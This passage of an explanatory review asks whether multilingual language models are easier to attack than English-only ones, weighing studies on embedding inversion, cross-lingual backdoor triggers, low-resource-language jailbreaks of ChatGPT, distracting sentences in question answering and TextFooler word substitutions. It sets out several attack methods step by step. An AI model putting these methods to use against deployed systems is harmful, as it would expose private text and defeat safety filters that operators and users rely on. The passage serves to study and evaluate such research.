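# Are multilingual language models more vulnerable to attack than monolingual English models?

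## What the claim says and what it compares

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to classify, search, translate or write. For years researchers trained most of their models on English. Since the late 2010s developers have also trained single models on dozens of languages, and companies worldwide now use them in search, chat assistants and content filters. Some security researchers suspect that the extra languages make a model easier to attack than one built for English alone. Few published experiments test this directly, and those that researchers cite as evidence do not all compare the same things.

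### Monolingual, multilingual and English-centred models

A monolingual model is one whose developers intended its training text to be in a single language, which need not be English. AlephBERT, for example, is a Hebrew model. Text from the web usually includes some in other languages, so the training text may not be entirely in the intended one. *No offence, Bert -- I insult only humans!* (2023), a study of attacks on filters for abusive comments, mentions monolingual models whose pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, included another language.

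The developers of a multilingual model deliberately train it on several languages, as with BLOOM, an openly available model from 2022. English-centred models fall between monolingual English models and multilingual ones, since they learn mostly from English but can still handle other languages. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma in this middle group, but *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025) gives Llama 3 as an example of a multilingual model. A result on Llama 3 can therefore count as evidence about multilingual models in one paper and about English-centred models in another, so it is safer to go by the model's name than by how a paper classifies it.

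### Attacks, and how researchers measure them

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer where a human reader would not. Suppose a passage says that settlers founded a town in 1820, and an attacker adds a sentence about a different town founded in 1875. A reader who is asked when the first town was founded still answers 1820. If the model answers 1875, the attack has worked. *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* (2021) tests question-answering systems with misleading statements of this general kind.

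A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. It appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be as short as the letters "cf". In an illustration from *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, a model learns that trigger from English examples and then also reacts to it in Spanish text, without retraining on Spanish. This is an example of cross-lingual transfer, in which what a model learns in one language affects its behaviour in another.

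Privacy attacks recover text that its owner wanted to keep private. Some target the training data. *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* (Chen, Lent and Bjerva, 2024) cites earlier work that extracted names and phone numbers from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The paper itself studies embedding inversion, which recovers a text from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Companies store embeddings in large databases so that software can search by meaning. Storing them is not very safe, though the belief that it is has been encouraged by the fact that people can't read the numbers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small that reproduced 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, under the study's rule for normalising text. The inputs were short,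 at 60 to 80 characters.

The model under attack is the victim model. Embedding inversion also needs an attacker model, which the attacker trains separately to recover text from stolen embeddings. The attacker model generates a candidate text, the attacker runs it through the victim model, and the attacker model revises the text using any difference between the resulting embedding and the stolen one. A study can vary the training languages of either model or both, so "multilingual" in a results table may refer to either.

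Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants, and that result depends on the attack. He and colleagues measure the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that set off the planted behaviour. In embedding inversion, the nearest equivalent is the share of texts that the attacker recovers exactly, but researchers often rely on scores for word overlap between the original and the reconstruction, which are not success rates. Figures from different kinds of attack therefore should not be compared directly.

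The companion measure is clean accuracy, a model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Someone who plants a backdoor wants clean accuracy to stay high, because a model that misbehaves on ordinary inputs attracts attention. This is why He and colleagues also run their tampered models on four standard multilingual benchmarks. Clean accuracy also matters in tests with adversarial inputs, because a model that already gets many answers wrong will look easy to attack if the tester counts every wrong answer as a successful attack.

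### Where the claim comes from

Chen, Biswas and colleagues (2024) state the claim broadly in the abstract of *Against All Odds*. They write that most security research has dealt with monolingual English models, but that emerging research suggests multilingual models "may be more vulnerable to various attacks than their monolingual counterparts". The quoted wording is unchanged in the version that AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, published in April 2025.

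*Against All Odds* studies only embedding inversion, so its claim about "various attacks" relies on three other papers cited in its introduction. Yong, Menghini and Bach bypassed ChatGPT's safety features by writing prompts in lower-resourced languages (languages with little digital text and few language tools), while the same defences worked in English. They compared languages within ChatGPT and did not test a monolingual model. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) describes how tampered data in a lower-resourced language can corrupt translations in widely used ones. It concludes that this makes multilingual translation systems more vulnerable, but its evidence concerns how tampering in one language affects others within such a system. The third paper, the first inversion study by Chen, Lent and Bjerva, is the only one that compares a multilingual model with a monolingual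 one.

Later papers state the claim more strongly than the original did. Chen, Lent and Bjerva wrote in their abstract that multilingual models "may be more vulnerable to inversion attacks", in part because defences designed for English may not work on them, and in their introduction they limited the better reconstruction to "certain languages". *Against All Odds*, by Chen and colleagues, cites the same paper for the finding that multilingual models *are* more vulnerable to inversion, and omits the point about defences. The omission matters because a failed defence leaves the defended system weaker, but doesn't show whether an undefended multilingual model gives away more text than a monolingual one. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024), from the same research group, keeps the point about defences but states without a hedge that traditional defences for monolingual models are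 ineffective for multilingual ones.

The claim's other main source is Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a survey in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds language software). In section 5.2 they say that emerging research suggests multilingual models may be "*more* vulnerable to attacks than their monolingual (English) counterparts". They cite the two papers on embedding inversion and, for backdoors, *TUBA* under an earlier title, but nothing there on adversarial inputs. The bracketed "English" is also a change from *Against All Odds*, which has "monolingual counterparts". That phrase would include a Hebrew-only or Chinese-only model, and Chen and colleagues attack one of each.

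Two of the three papers behind the survey's sentence come from one laboratory and use closely related methods, so the sources are less independent than the list of citations suggests. Chen, Lent and Bjerva wrote the first inversion paper, wrote *Against All Odds* with Russa Biswas, and are three of the survey's six authors. It is normal for a group to cite its own results, and no reason to doubt them. The third paper, by He and colleagues, comes from a separate group. They test whether tampering with training data in one or two languages changes a model's behaviour in the others. Their victim models include BLOOM, GPT-4o and the three English-centred models mentioned above. They present the attack as a danger to all of these, and do not compare a multilingual victim with a monolingual one.

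### What the survey counted

The sentence in section 5.2 is not a result of the survey. Lent and colleagues wanted to learn whether security researchers in language processing follow the ethical habits of cybersecurity, such as telling a company about a weakness before publishing it. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of peer-reviewed papers, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid biasing the sample, and excluded preprints because no reviewer had vetted them. They found 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. For each paper, they recorded the type of attack, the models, the languages and how it dealt with ethics. They did not record attack success rates, so the survey cannot show by itself that one kind of model is weaker than another.

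English appears in 97% of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues reviewed, and most of the papers use no other language. The sample covers 22 human languages, many of which appear in only one paper, and by their count only one paper studies a truly low-resource language, Tibetan. To check coverage, they traced citations from 11 widely cited papers and estimated that their sample includes more than 35% of the security work at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The sample stops in late 2024 and leaves out security conferences and preprints, so the 97% describes one research community over six years. Still, the focus on English explains why there is little evidence on multilingual models. The lack of testing is a good reason to worry about those models, but a poor basis for judging whether they are more vulnerable than English-only ones.

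### Three questions in one sentence

"Multilingual models are more vulnerable than monolingual ones" can mean at least three things, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose two models classify product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. One handles only English, and the other handles English, Spanish and Swahili. A tester changes a few words in each review and counts how often each model's classification changes, using only reviews that the model classified correctly before the edit.

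| Victim model | Language of the review | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual English | English | 90% | 40% |
| Multilingual | English | 88% | 30% |
| Multilingual | Spanish | 85% | 35% |
| Multilingual | Swahili | 70% | 60% |

In a same-language comparison, a monolingual and a multilingual model are attacked on inputs in the same language. Here, English is the only language both models support, and the multilingual model is less vulnerable, at 30% versus 40% for the monolingual model.

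A between-language comparison tests attacks on one model in several languages. It might show, for example, that a multilingual model is twice as easy to attack in Swahili as in English. That result is useful to anyone with Swahili-speaking users, but it doesn't show whether a monolingual model would have done better, because the comparison doesn't include one.

A weakest-language comparison ranks models by the language in which each is easiest to attack. The multilingual model's worst figure is 60% and the monolingual model's is 40%, so the same table now shows the multilingual model as more vulnerable. A writer could defend multilingual models by quoting the English rows or condemn them by quoting the Swahili row, and would be reporting the numbers correctly either way.

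In symbols, write *a*(*m*, *l*) for the attack success rate against model *m* in language *l*. The three quantities are then:

- same-language: *a*(multilingual, *l*) − *a*(monolingual, *l*)
- between-language: *a*(multilingual, *l*) − *a*(multilingual, *l*′)
- weakest-language: max over *l* of *a*(multilingual, *l*) − max over *l* of *a*(monolingual, *l*), with each maximum running over the languages that the model supports

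The last of these, the weakest-language measure, is biased against multilingual models, because the maximum of a list can never be smaller than the maximum of part of that list. If two models are equally easy to attack in English and one also supports twenty other languages, that model can only score the same as the English model or worse. This is arguably fair, since each additional language gives an attacker another thing to try. But the same would be true even if training on many languages had no effect on how the model handles English, so the result is not evidence that multilingual training weakens a model.

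Which comparison matters depends largely on who chooses the language. Someone typing prompts into a chatbot can pick whichever language works best, so the weakest language is the one to examine for that threat. A thief who copies a database of embeddings has to take whatever languages the customers wrote in. Suppose the attacker in the example must also take reviews as they come, and that 90% of the reviews the multilingual model classifies correctly are in English, 8% in Spanish and 2% in Swahili. The overall success rate is then 0.90 × 30% + 0.08 × 35% + 0.02 × 60%, or 31%, which is well below the English model's 40%. If most of the customers wrote in Swahili, the rate would be well above 40%.

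The table has no rows for the English model on Spanish and Swahili reviews because those results would reveal little about security. With two possible verdicts, a model that cannot read Swahili will be right about half the time by luck, and flipping a lucky guess is weak evidence of vulnerability. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy before the attack, also affects the rows in the table. The multilingual model gets 700 of 1,000 Swahili reviews right, and the attack flips 420 of those. A tester who counted every wrong answer after the attack would find 720 errors and might report a rate of 72%, although the model had already made 300 of those errors before the attack.

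*Against All Odds* and the survey both use the word "counterparts", which suggests a same-language comparison between two models for the same job, one with more languages than the other. However, Lent and colleagues title the survey's paragraph "Security As Strong As Its Weakest Link" and go on to discuss the ChatGPT and translation studies in it, which makes it an argument about the weakest language. The ChatGPT result is a between-language comparison. *TUBA* traces how a backdoor spreads between the languages of one model, which is closer to a between-language comparison than to either of the other two kinds.

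The two inversion papers both have columns headed "mono" and "multi", but the labels mean different things. In the main results of Chen, Lent and Bjerva, the labels show whether the *attacker* model was trained on one language or four, and the victim is the same multilingual model throughout. In *Against All Odds*, Chen and colleagues use the labels for the victim.

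## Misleading sentences in question answering: BERT and multilingual BERT

In 2021, Sara Rosenthal, Mihaela Bornea and Avirup Sil of IBM Research published *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, an early comparison of how an English model and a multilingual one handle adversarial inputs in the same language. They added misleading English sentences to English passages, then asked both models questions about the passages. The multilingual model lost far more of its accuracy. Both models date from 2018 and are very small by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest and is weak evidence about the systems companies run today.

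In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the English model of the same name on books and English Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the model predict them. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, learned the same way from Wikipedia in 104 languages. Rosenthal and colleagues then fine-tuned both models (trained them further on a single task) using SQuAD, a collection of English questions about Wikipedia passages with more than 87,000 training examples. For each question, the model must mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage.

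The score is F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. If *P* is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A model that answers "artist Millard Sheets" when the correct answer is "Millard Sheets" has *P* = 2/3 and *R* = 1, for an F1 of 0.8. The reported score is the average over all questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

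### From question to false statement

Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced this attack in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), wording each added sentence to resemble the question. Rosenthal and colleagues automated the process. Their software first marks the question word, the words that go with it and any names. One of eight rules then turns the question into a statement with a blank, so that "What is the oldest cafe in Paris?" becomes "___ is the oldest cafe in Paris". The software fills the blank or leaves it out, and either keeps the names from the question or replaces one of them. That gives four variants, shown here with invented fillings:

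| Variant | Sentence added to the passage |
|---|---|
| Random answer, original question | RCA Records is the oldest cafe in Paris |
| Random answer, altered question | RCA Records is the oldest cafe in Lima |
| No answer, original question | is the oldest cafe in Paris |
| No answer, altered question | is the oldest cafe in Lima |

The random answer is a name from the SQuAD training data, or a made-up date or number. It is the same type as the system's answer on the original passage, so if the system names a person, the false answer is also a person. The finished sentence goes into the passage at a random position, because a system could easily learn to ignore a sentence that always came first or last.

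Two native English speakers checked 100 passages, 80 of which contained a false sentence, to test whether people would notice it. They correctly identified the sentence that did not belong, or said there was none, 95% of the time from the passage alone and 99% of the time after seeing the question. But they had been asked to look for an odd sentence, which makes one easier to spot. Jia and Liang had people answer the questions instead, and the participants' F1 fell by 3.4 points when the passage had a single added sentence. In that attack, the added sentence changed the question's details. The variant with the original question and a random answer is harsher because it directly contradicts the passage, and nobody measured how well people answer under it. It is therefore a less clean example of an adversarial input, though this objection applies equally to both models.

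### The English results

The table shows F1 on SQuAD's development set and on the English test questions of MLQA (Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues, 2019), a question-answering test in seven languages. The percentages are changes relative to the same model's clean score.

| False sentence | BERT, SQuAD | mBERT, SQuAD | BERT, MLQA | mBERT, MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 89.0 | 69.2 | 80.4 |
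| Random answer, original question | 39.3 (−54%) | 13.0 (−85%) | 29.2 (−58%) | 11.8 (−85%) |
| Random answer, altered question | 47.8 (−44%) | 38.3 (−57%) | 37.3 (−46%) | 37.9 (−53%) |
| No answer, altered question | 76.9 (−11%) | 62.5 (−30%) | 58.8 (−15%) | 56.2 (−30%) |
| No answer, original question | 87.2 (+1%) | 67.8 (−24%) | 69.6 (+1%) | 60.0 (−25%) |

On SQuAD, the strongest attack lowered BERT's score by 46.7 points and mBERT's by 76.0. Adding a sentence that repeated the question's words without an answer (last row) lowered mBERT's score by 21.2 points, while BERT's rose by 1.2. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that BERT detects the missing answer and that the sentence's structure helps direct it to the right place. They did not test this, and they do not report which words mBERT selected instead.

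The MLQA figures agree, with one exception. When the false sentence had a random answer and an altered question, the two models scored nearly the same, at 37.3 and 37.9. mBERT's drop was larger only because it started 11.2 points higher, so accuracy under that attack gives no reason to prefer BERT.

### Was it a fair contest?

The English BERT in the attack study was weaker than it should have been, with an F1 of 86.0 on SQuAD. Devlin and colleagues reported 88.5 for the same size of BERT. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 88.0 over three runs, and *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 87.2 over ten. The attack study's mBERT scored 89.0, slightly above the 88.5 that Lewis and colleagues obtained and the 88.4 that Rust and colleagues obtained. mBERT therefore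 led by 3.0 points in the attack study, compared with only 0.4 when Rust and colleagues fine-tuned both models in the same way.

The mismatch is worse on MLQA. Lewis and colleagues tested a larger BERT, mBERT and another multilingual model, XLM, and each scored 10.8 to 12.7 points lower on MLQA's English questions than on SQuAD. Part of that gap arises because MLQA accepts only one reference answer per question. In the attack study, BERT scored 16.8 points lower on MLQA than on SQuAD, while mBERT scored 8.6 points lower. Rosenthal and colleagues do not explain what held the English model back. They chose their training settings using MLQA's development questions and applied them to every model, which may have suited mBERT better.

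BERT's low clean score does not by itself overturn the result. A BERT that answered more questions correctly before the attack would probably also answer more correctly during it, which would widen the gap on SQuAD. But whatever lowered the clean score may also have changed how BERT reacts to added sentences, and there is no way to tell in which direction. I would therefore give the SQuAD comparison some weight and the MLQA comparison rather less.

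Chance is a less serious problem. Rosenthal and colleagues give single figures without repeated runs or error bars, although fine-tuning the same model twice gives slightly different results. Over ten runs on Jia and Liang's version of the attack, Zhou and colleagues found that F1 had a standard deviation of 0.57 points for BERT and 1.18 for XLNet, another English model. If both models in the attack study varied as much as XLNet, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the 26.3-point gap under the strongest attack on SQuAD, but it could easily explain the 0.6-point difference on MLQA.

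The two models also differ in more than their number of languages:

- BERT's training text included 800 million words from books, which mBERT's did not.
- mBERT has a vocabulary of 119,547 word pieces and BERT one of about 30,000. At 768 numbers per piece, that gives mBERT roughly 69 million extra parameters, though English text uses only some of them.
- mBERT's developers reduced the share of training time that went to large languages such as English.
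- The false answers may have suited one model better than the other, because their type depends on a system's own prediction. A more accurate system gives the attacker a better guide to what a convincing false answer looks like.

The last difference cannot explain the results for sentences with no answer in them, where mBERT also did much worse. The others are still possible explanations. English-only models also differ from one another. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Jia and Liang's attack lowered BERT's score by 27% and XLNet's by 23%. One English model and one multilingual model are therefore too few to show that the extra languages caused the difference.

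### False sentences in seven languages

MLQA has the same questions in several languages, so a tester can ask a question in Hindi about a passage in Spanish. Rosenthal and colleagues averaged mBERT's scores over all 49 pairings of question language and passage language. Fine-tuned on English alone, mBERT had a mean F1 of 52.1 before the attack. The strongest variant, a random answer with the original question, had very different effects depending on its language:

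| Language of the false sentence | Mean F1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| The question's | 7.5 | 86% |
| English | 17.2 | 67% |
| German | 23.2 | 55% |
| The passage's | 24.8 | 52% |
| Chinese | 29.5 | 43% |

In 42 of the 49 pairings, the question and the passage are in different languages. A false sentence in the question's language is then the only part of the passage in that language, and it shares most of its words with the question, so a system that relies on matching words will tend to pick it. XLM lost only 8.2 points on average when the question and passage languages differed, which Lewis and colleagues took as a sign that such models do more than match words. The attack results suggest that mBERT, at least, still relied heavily on matching when word matching was possible. An English-only model could not take this test, so it does not compare multilingual and English-only models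 on the same language.

English sentences misled mBERT more than German or Chinese ones did, whatever the language of the question. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the model gives priority to English, which is plausible for a model fine-tuned only on English questions. But they wrote every false sentence in English and machine-translated them into the other languages, so the German and Chinese versions may have been less convincing because of poor translation.

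### How far extra training helped

The first remedy was to translate the SQuAD training data into the six other languages, an approach that Bornea, Pan and colleagues also explored in *Multilingual Transfer Learning for QA Using Translation as Data Augmentation*. Training on the translated data raised mBERT's mean clean score from 52.1 to 58.3 but gave little protection. The strongest attack, in the question's language, still reduced the score to about 9.

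It is unclear whether the extra training on translated data weakened the preference for English. Rosenthal and colleagues say that Chinese false sentences became much more effective after this training, but two of their results tables label the same figures differently. Scores listed under Chinese in one table appear under the question's language in the other, and scores listed under the question's language in the first appear under English in the second.

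Training on examples of the attack worked much better. With English training data only, adding passages that contained the strongest kind of false sentence raised mBERT's score under that attack from 7.5 to 33.9 but lowered its score on clean passages by 3.3 points. When the training data also included translations, the score under attack rose to at least 54.1, whichever table has the right labels, and clean accuracy barely changed. Some of the protection carried over to other variants, as a model trained only on random answers with altered questions also did far better against the original-question version.

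These recoveries started from the same pretrained mBERT, so much of its weakness came from its fine-tuning data rather than being a fixed result of learning 104 languages. However, the test favored recovery because the training and test sentences were made in nearly the same way. Rosenthal and colleagues also did not give BERT the same extra training, so their results don't show whether the gap between the two models would remain. English models do benefit from this kind of training. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) used it with other techniques on ELECTRA, an English model of BERT's size, and closed 94.9% of the gap between its accuracy with and without attacks.

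### Later evidence

No published study appears to have replicated the English comparison with mBERT or with XLM-R, a later multilingual model trained on web text. Results differ on which of the two is more robust in studies that compare them. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets* (2024), mBERT appeared more robust than XLM-R on altered inputs for recognising names and choosing titles. In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (2021), a large version of XLM-R was the most robust to inputs that mix languages. mBERT's results are therefore a poor guide to multilingual models in general.

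Newer work on distracting text also leaves out monolingual models, but it bears on the finding about the question's language. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2025) tested Aya Expanse, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, in versions with three to nine billion parameters. Each model received one passage with the answer, in a language other than the question's, and three related passages without the answer. On a set of open-ended questions, the three distracting passages lowered accuracy by 11.4 to 24.1 points when they were in the question's language and by 9.0 to 23.4 points when they were in other languages. For any one model, the drop differed by at most 4.2 points between the two conditions.

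For mBERT, the equivalent difference was at least 12.7 points, even when the false sentence contained no answer. The comparison is loose because Qi and colleagues used real Wikipedia passages rather than sentences built to copy the question. The question's language may still affect newer models in other ways. In an exploratory analysis in *XHotpotQA* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2 72B scored 14 to 22 points higher when the passage containing the answer was in the same language as the question. Only 205 of about 5,000 questions met that condition, and they may have been easier for other reasons.

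## Word-substitution attacks on classifiers in up to 70 languages

The multilingual model did much worse than the English one in the question-answering study, but a larger experiment by Heather Lent, first author of the survey that helped to spread the vulnerability claim, mostly found the opposite. In *Beyond Weaponization*, Lent (2025) attacked text classifiers built on monolingual and multilingual models in up to 70 languages. Three of the four multilingual models nearly always resisted better than the best monolingual ones. The fourth, mBERT, did about the same or worse. However, the models differ in so many other ways that the results can't show how much the extra languages contributed.

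### How TextFooler works

Lent's main attack is an adaptation of TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues designed for English in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). The attacker cannot see inside the classifier but can send it any text and read the probability it gives to each label. Starting from a sentence that the classifier labels correctly, the original attack works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how the probabilities change. Rank the words by the size of the effect, leaving out very common ones such as "the" and "when".
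2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms. Keep those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical embeddings score 1) and the same part of speech.
3. Try each neighbour in the sentence. Discard any that changes the meaning of the whole sentence too much, according to a separate model that compares sentence embeddings.
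4. If any remaining version flips the label, choose the one closest to the original sentence and stop. Otherwise keep the replacement that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and move on to the next word.

For the ranking, let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability of the correct label *y* for sentence *x*, and let *x*∖*w* be the sentence without the word *w*. If deleting *w* leaves the predicted label unchanged, the importance of *w* is *P*(*y* | *x*) − *P*(*y* | *x*∖*w*). If the predicted label changes to *y*′, the attack adds the increase in the new label's probability, *P*(*y*′ | *x*∖*w*) − *P*(*y*′ | *x*). Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a probability of 0.80 for the correct label, "health", and 0.10 for "science", and deleting "virus" changes these to 0.35 and 0.50. The importance of "virus" is then 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85.

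In one film review, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which reversed the classifier's label. When BERT sorted English news stories by topic, the attack cut its accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, flipping about 87% of its correct answers.

### Running the attack without language tools

Many of Lent's 70 languages have no list of common words, no software for labelling parts of speech and no model for comparing sentences. Lent therefore dropped the three checks that need them and accepted the first altered sentence that flipped the label. The synonym embeddings exist only for English, so Lent replaced them with FastText, a collection of word embeddings in 157 languages, and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.6. The adapted attack changed 14% of the words on average.

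FastText was not built to find synonyms, so the substitutes the attack draws from it can be misspellings or words that change a sentence's meaning. In an English sentence about a television programme, the attack changed "theme" to "leitmotif", "book" to "boook" and "stories" to "sotries", and the classifier's label changed from entertainment to health. FastText builds a word's embedding partly from the letter sequences inside it, so misspellings tend to land near the correct spelling. In a Haitian Creole sentence on Vatican City, the attack changed the population from 800 to 106, which made the sentence false but kept its topic as geography.

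Lent had proficient speakers of eight languages check ten altered SIB200 sentences each. They judged that 75 of the 80 (93.75%) kept their original topic. In one of the five failures, replacing "people" with "tourists" made a science sentence also fit the travel label. Only 36.25% of the sentences were both fluent and grammatical, and about a third were ungrammatical.

The 93.75% figure is probably somewhat generous, because the checkers saw the original sentence, its correct label and the changes marked in colour. They were judging a proposed answer instead of choosing a label themselves. Jin and colleagues gave their human judges a shuffled mix of original and altered texts to label, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Lent's sample is also small. With 5 failures in 80, the true failure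 rate could reasonably be between about 3% and 14%, and nobody checked the other dataset.

Poor replacements are common even when an attack checks their quality. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that four widely used methods of choosing replacements produce a large fraction that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that 38% of the changes made by two leading synonym attacks introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the checks enough to preserve meaning and grammar, attack success fell by more than 70 percentage points. Lent's success rates are therefore best read as a measure of how models handle small, often clumsy edits, and probably overstate what an attacker could do unnoticed.

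This matters more when comparing languages than when comparing two models under the same attack in the same language, because those two models get their replacements from the same list. A low success rate in one language could mean that the classifier is robust, or that FastText offered few usable replacements. Lent also does not explain how the attack divides Chinese and Japanese text into words, which neither language separates with spaces.

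### A round trip through Zulu

The second attack translates a sentence into Zulu and back again, using a translation model from Meta that covers all 70 languages. The classifier then receives a slightly garbled version of the sentence in its original language. Lent took the idea from Yong, Menghini and Bach's attack on GPT-4's safety filter, in which the prompts were still in Zulu or another lower-resourced language when they reached GPT-4.

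Round-trip translation is a weaker attack than TextFooler because it doesn't use the classifier's answers. TextFooler keeps changing a sentence until a particular model misclassifies it, whereas round-trip translation gives every model the same altered sentence, which makes it a useful second test for comparing models. However, translation quality varies by language, and Lent's checkers examined none of the translated sentences, so some of the "successful" attacks may have changed the sentence's topic.

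### The datasets and the models

Both datasets test whether a classifier can identify the topic of a short text. SIB200 sorts sentences from Wikimedia sites such as Wikinews into seven topics, and Taxi1500 sorts Bible verses into six. SIB200 has only 701 training examples per language and Taxi1500 has 860, compared with 120,000 in the English news collection that Jin and colleagues used.

The monolingual victim models come from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which trained 1,154 small models for 350 languages. For each language, it trained models on 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of text where that much was available. It adjusted these amounts because some writing systems need more bytes than others for the same content. Khmer, for example, needs almost four times as many as English. The models trained on the two smaller amounts have 39 million parameters (the numbers a model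 adjusts during training), and those trained on the two larger amounts have 125 million. Each model has its own vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces. As with other monolingual models, the training text may include a little text in other languages.

The multilingual models attacked are mBERT, two sizes of XLM-R, and Glot500, which covers about 500 languages. Lent fine-tuned each of the eight models in the study separately on each language and dataset, using three random seeds. Across 70 languages and two datasets, this produced over 3,000 classifiers, although some languages lack one or more of the models. Lent also tried mT5, a multilingual text generator, but left it out because some of its classifiers did no better than chance.

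Lent's main results use only the 45 languages that all eight models cover. Seven are high-resourced, including English, Arabic and Japanese, 30 are medium-resourced and eight are lower-resourced. The lower-resourced group is less varied than its size suggests, since it contains Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Kyrgyz, Malayalam, Telugu and two entries for Norwegian, for which Lent's language list gives the same test data. A language needed at least 1 GB of text to be included, which excluded Haitian Creole and Yoruba.

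### Results in the 45 shared languages

The table gives the average attack success rate for TextFooler. Lower is better for the model.

| Victim model | SIB200, lower-resourced | SIB200, medium | SIB200, high | Taxi1500, lower-resourced | Taxi1500, medium | Taxi1500, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish 5 MB | 84% | 90% | 77% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| Goldfish 10 MB | 84% | 85% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 77% |
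| Goldfish 100 MB | 56% | 54% | 43% | 62% | 73% | 70% |
| Goldfish 1 GB | 50% | 45% | 34% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| mBERT | 57% | 50% | 45% | 63% | 72% | 68% |
| XLM-R base | 44% | 41% | 29% | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| XLM-R large | 39% | 34% | 26% | 58% | 64% | 58% |
| Glot500 | 42% | 45% | 33% | 52% | 58% | 54% |

The monolingual models differ from one another more than the best of them differs from the multilingual models. On SIB200 in high-resourced languages, attacks succeeded 77% of the time against the smallest Goldfish model (5 MB) and 34% of the time against the largest (1 GB). Multilingual models therefore look far safer than the 5 MB model, but mBERT looks less safe than the 1 GB model.

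Lent attacked each classifier only on the items it had labelled correctly, an average of 134 per classifier, so the items differed between models. In high-resourced languages, the 5 MB model labelled only 42% of the SIB200 test sentences correctly, and some of those correct answers were probably close to guesses, which almost any edit would change. Jin and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models were generally harder to attack.

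The 1 GB Goldfish and XLM-R base are much more closely matched. Their average clean accuracy was identical in all three language groups on Taxi1500, at 65% to 67%, and never differed by more than one point on SIB200. Yet XLM-R base was harder to attack, by 4 to 6 points on SIB200 and by 11 to 14 points on Taxi1500. This is the study's strongest evidence against the idea that multilingual models are generally more vulnerable, because a difference in clean accuracy cannot explain the result.

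Success rates vary widely within each group. Lent does not define the ± figures in the results, but they appear to be standard deviations across languages. For high-resourced languages on SIB200, they are 17 points for the 1 GB Goldfish and 14 for XLM-R base. This group has only seven languages, so the 5-point gap between the two models' averages could easily be chance. The 30 medium-resourced languages are more informative. Their gap is 4 points on SIB200 and 11 on Taxi1500, with standard errors of about 1.6 and 2.9 points if each language counts as an independent observation. These errors are probably too small because many of the languages are related, but comparing the two models language by language would cancel out some of the variation. Lent reports no such test.

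The round-trip attack also succeeded less often against XLM-R base than against the 1 GB Goldfish, but the gaps were smaller. On SIB200, its success rate was 11% to 15% against XLM-R base and 12% to 17% against the Goldfish model. The attacks succeeded less often against XLM-R base in all twelve comparisons (two attacks, two datasets and three language groups).

### Were the larger monolingual models safer than mBERT?

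Lent writes that the 100 MB and 1 GB Goldfish models are more secure than mBERT. The results for the 1 GB model on SIB200 support this. TextFooler's success rate was 5 to 11 percentage points lower against it than against mBERT. In lower-resourced languages, the round-trip attack succeeded 15% of the time against the Goldfish model and 34% of the time against mBERT.

On Taxi1500, TextFooler was one or two points less successful against mBERT than against the 1 GB Goldfish in every language group. That difference is small compared with the spread of 9 to 18 points across languages, so these results are effectively a tie. The 100 MB model did better than mBERT in six of the twelve combinations of attack, dataset and language group, worse in four and the same in two. The claim holds for the 1 GB model on SIB200, but it is too strong as a general statement about both models.

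mBERT's weak showing on SIB200 fits the question-answering result. Since XLM-R and Glot500 did better than the same monolingual models, the weakness seems to belong to mBERT and not to multilingual models in general. Lent's background discussion nonetheless says that multilingual models lag behind monolingual ones in security as well as in performance. The experiment gives little support for that, and its conclusion is closer to the reverse: the larger multilingual models come out ahead, and most lower-resourced languages don't have enough text to train a bigger monolingual model.

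### Differences between languages

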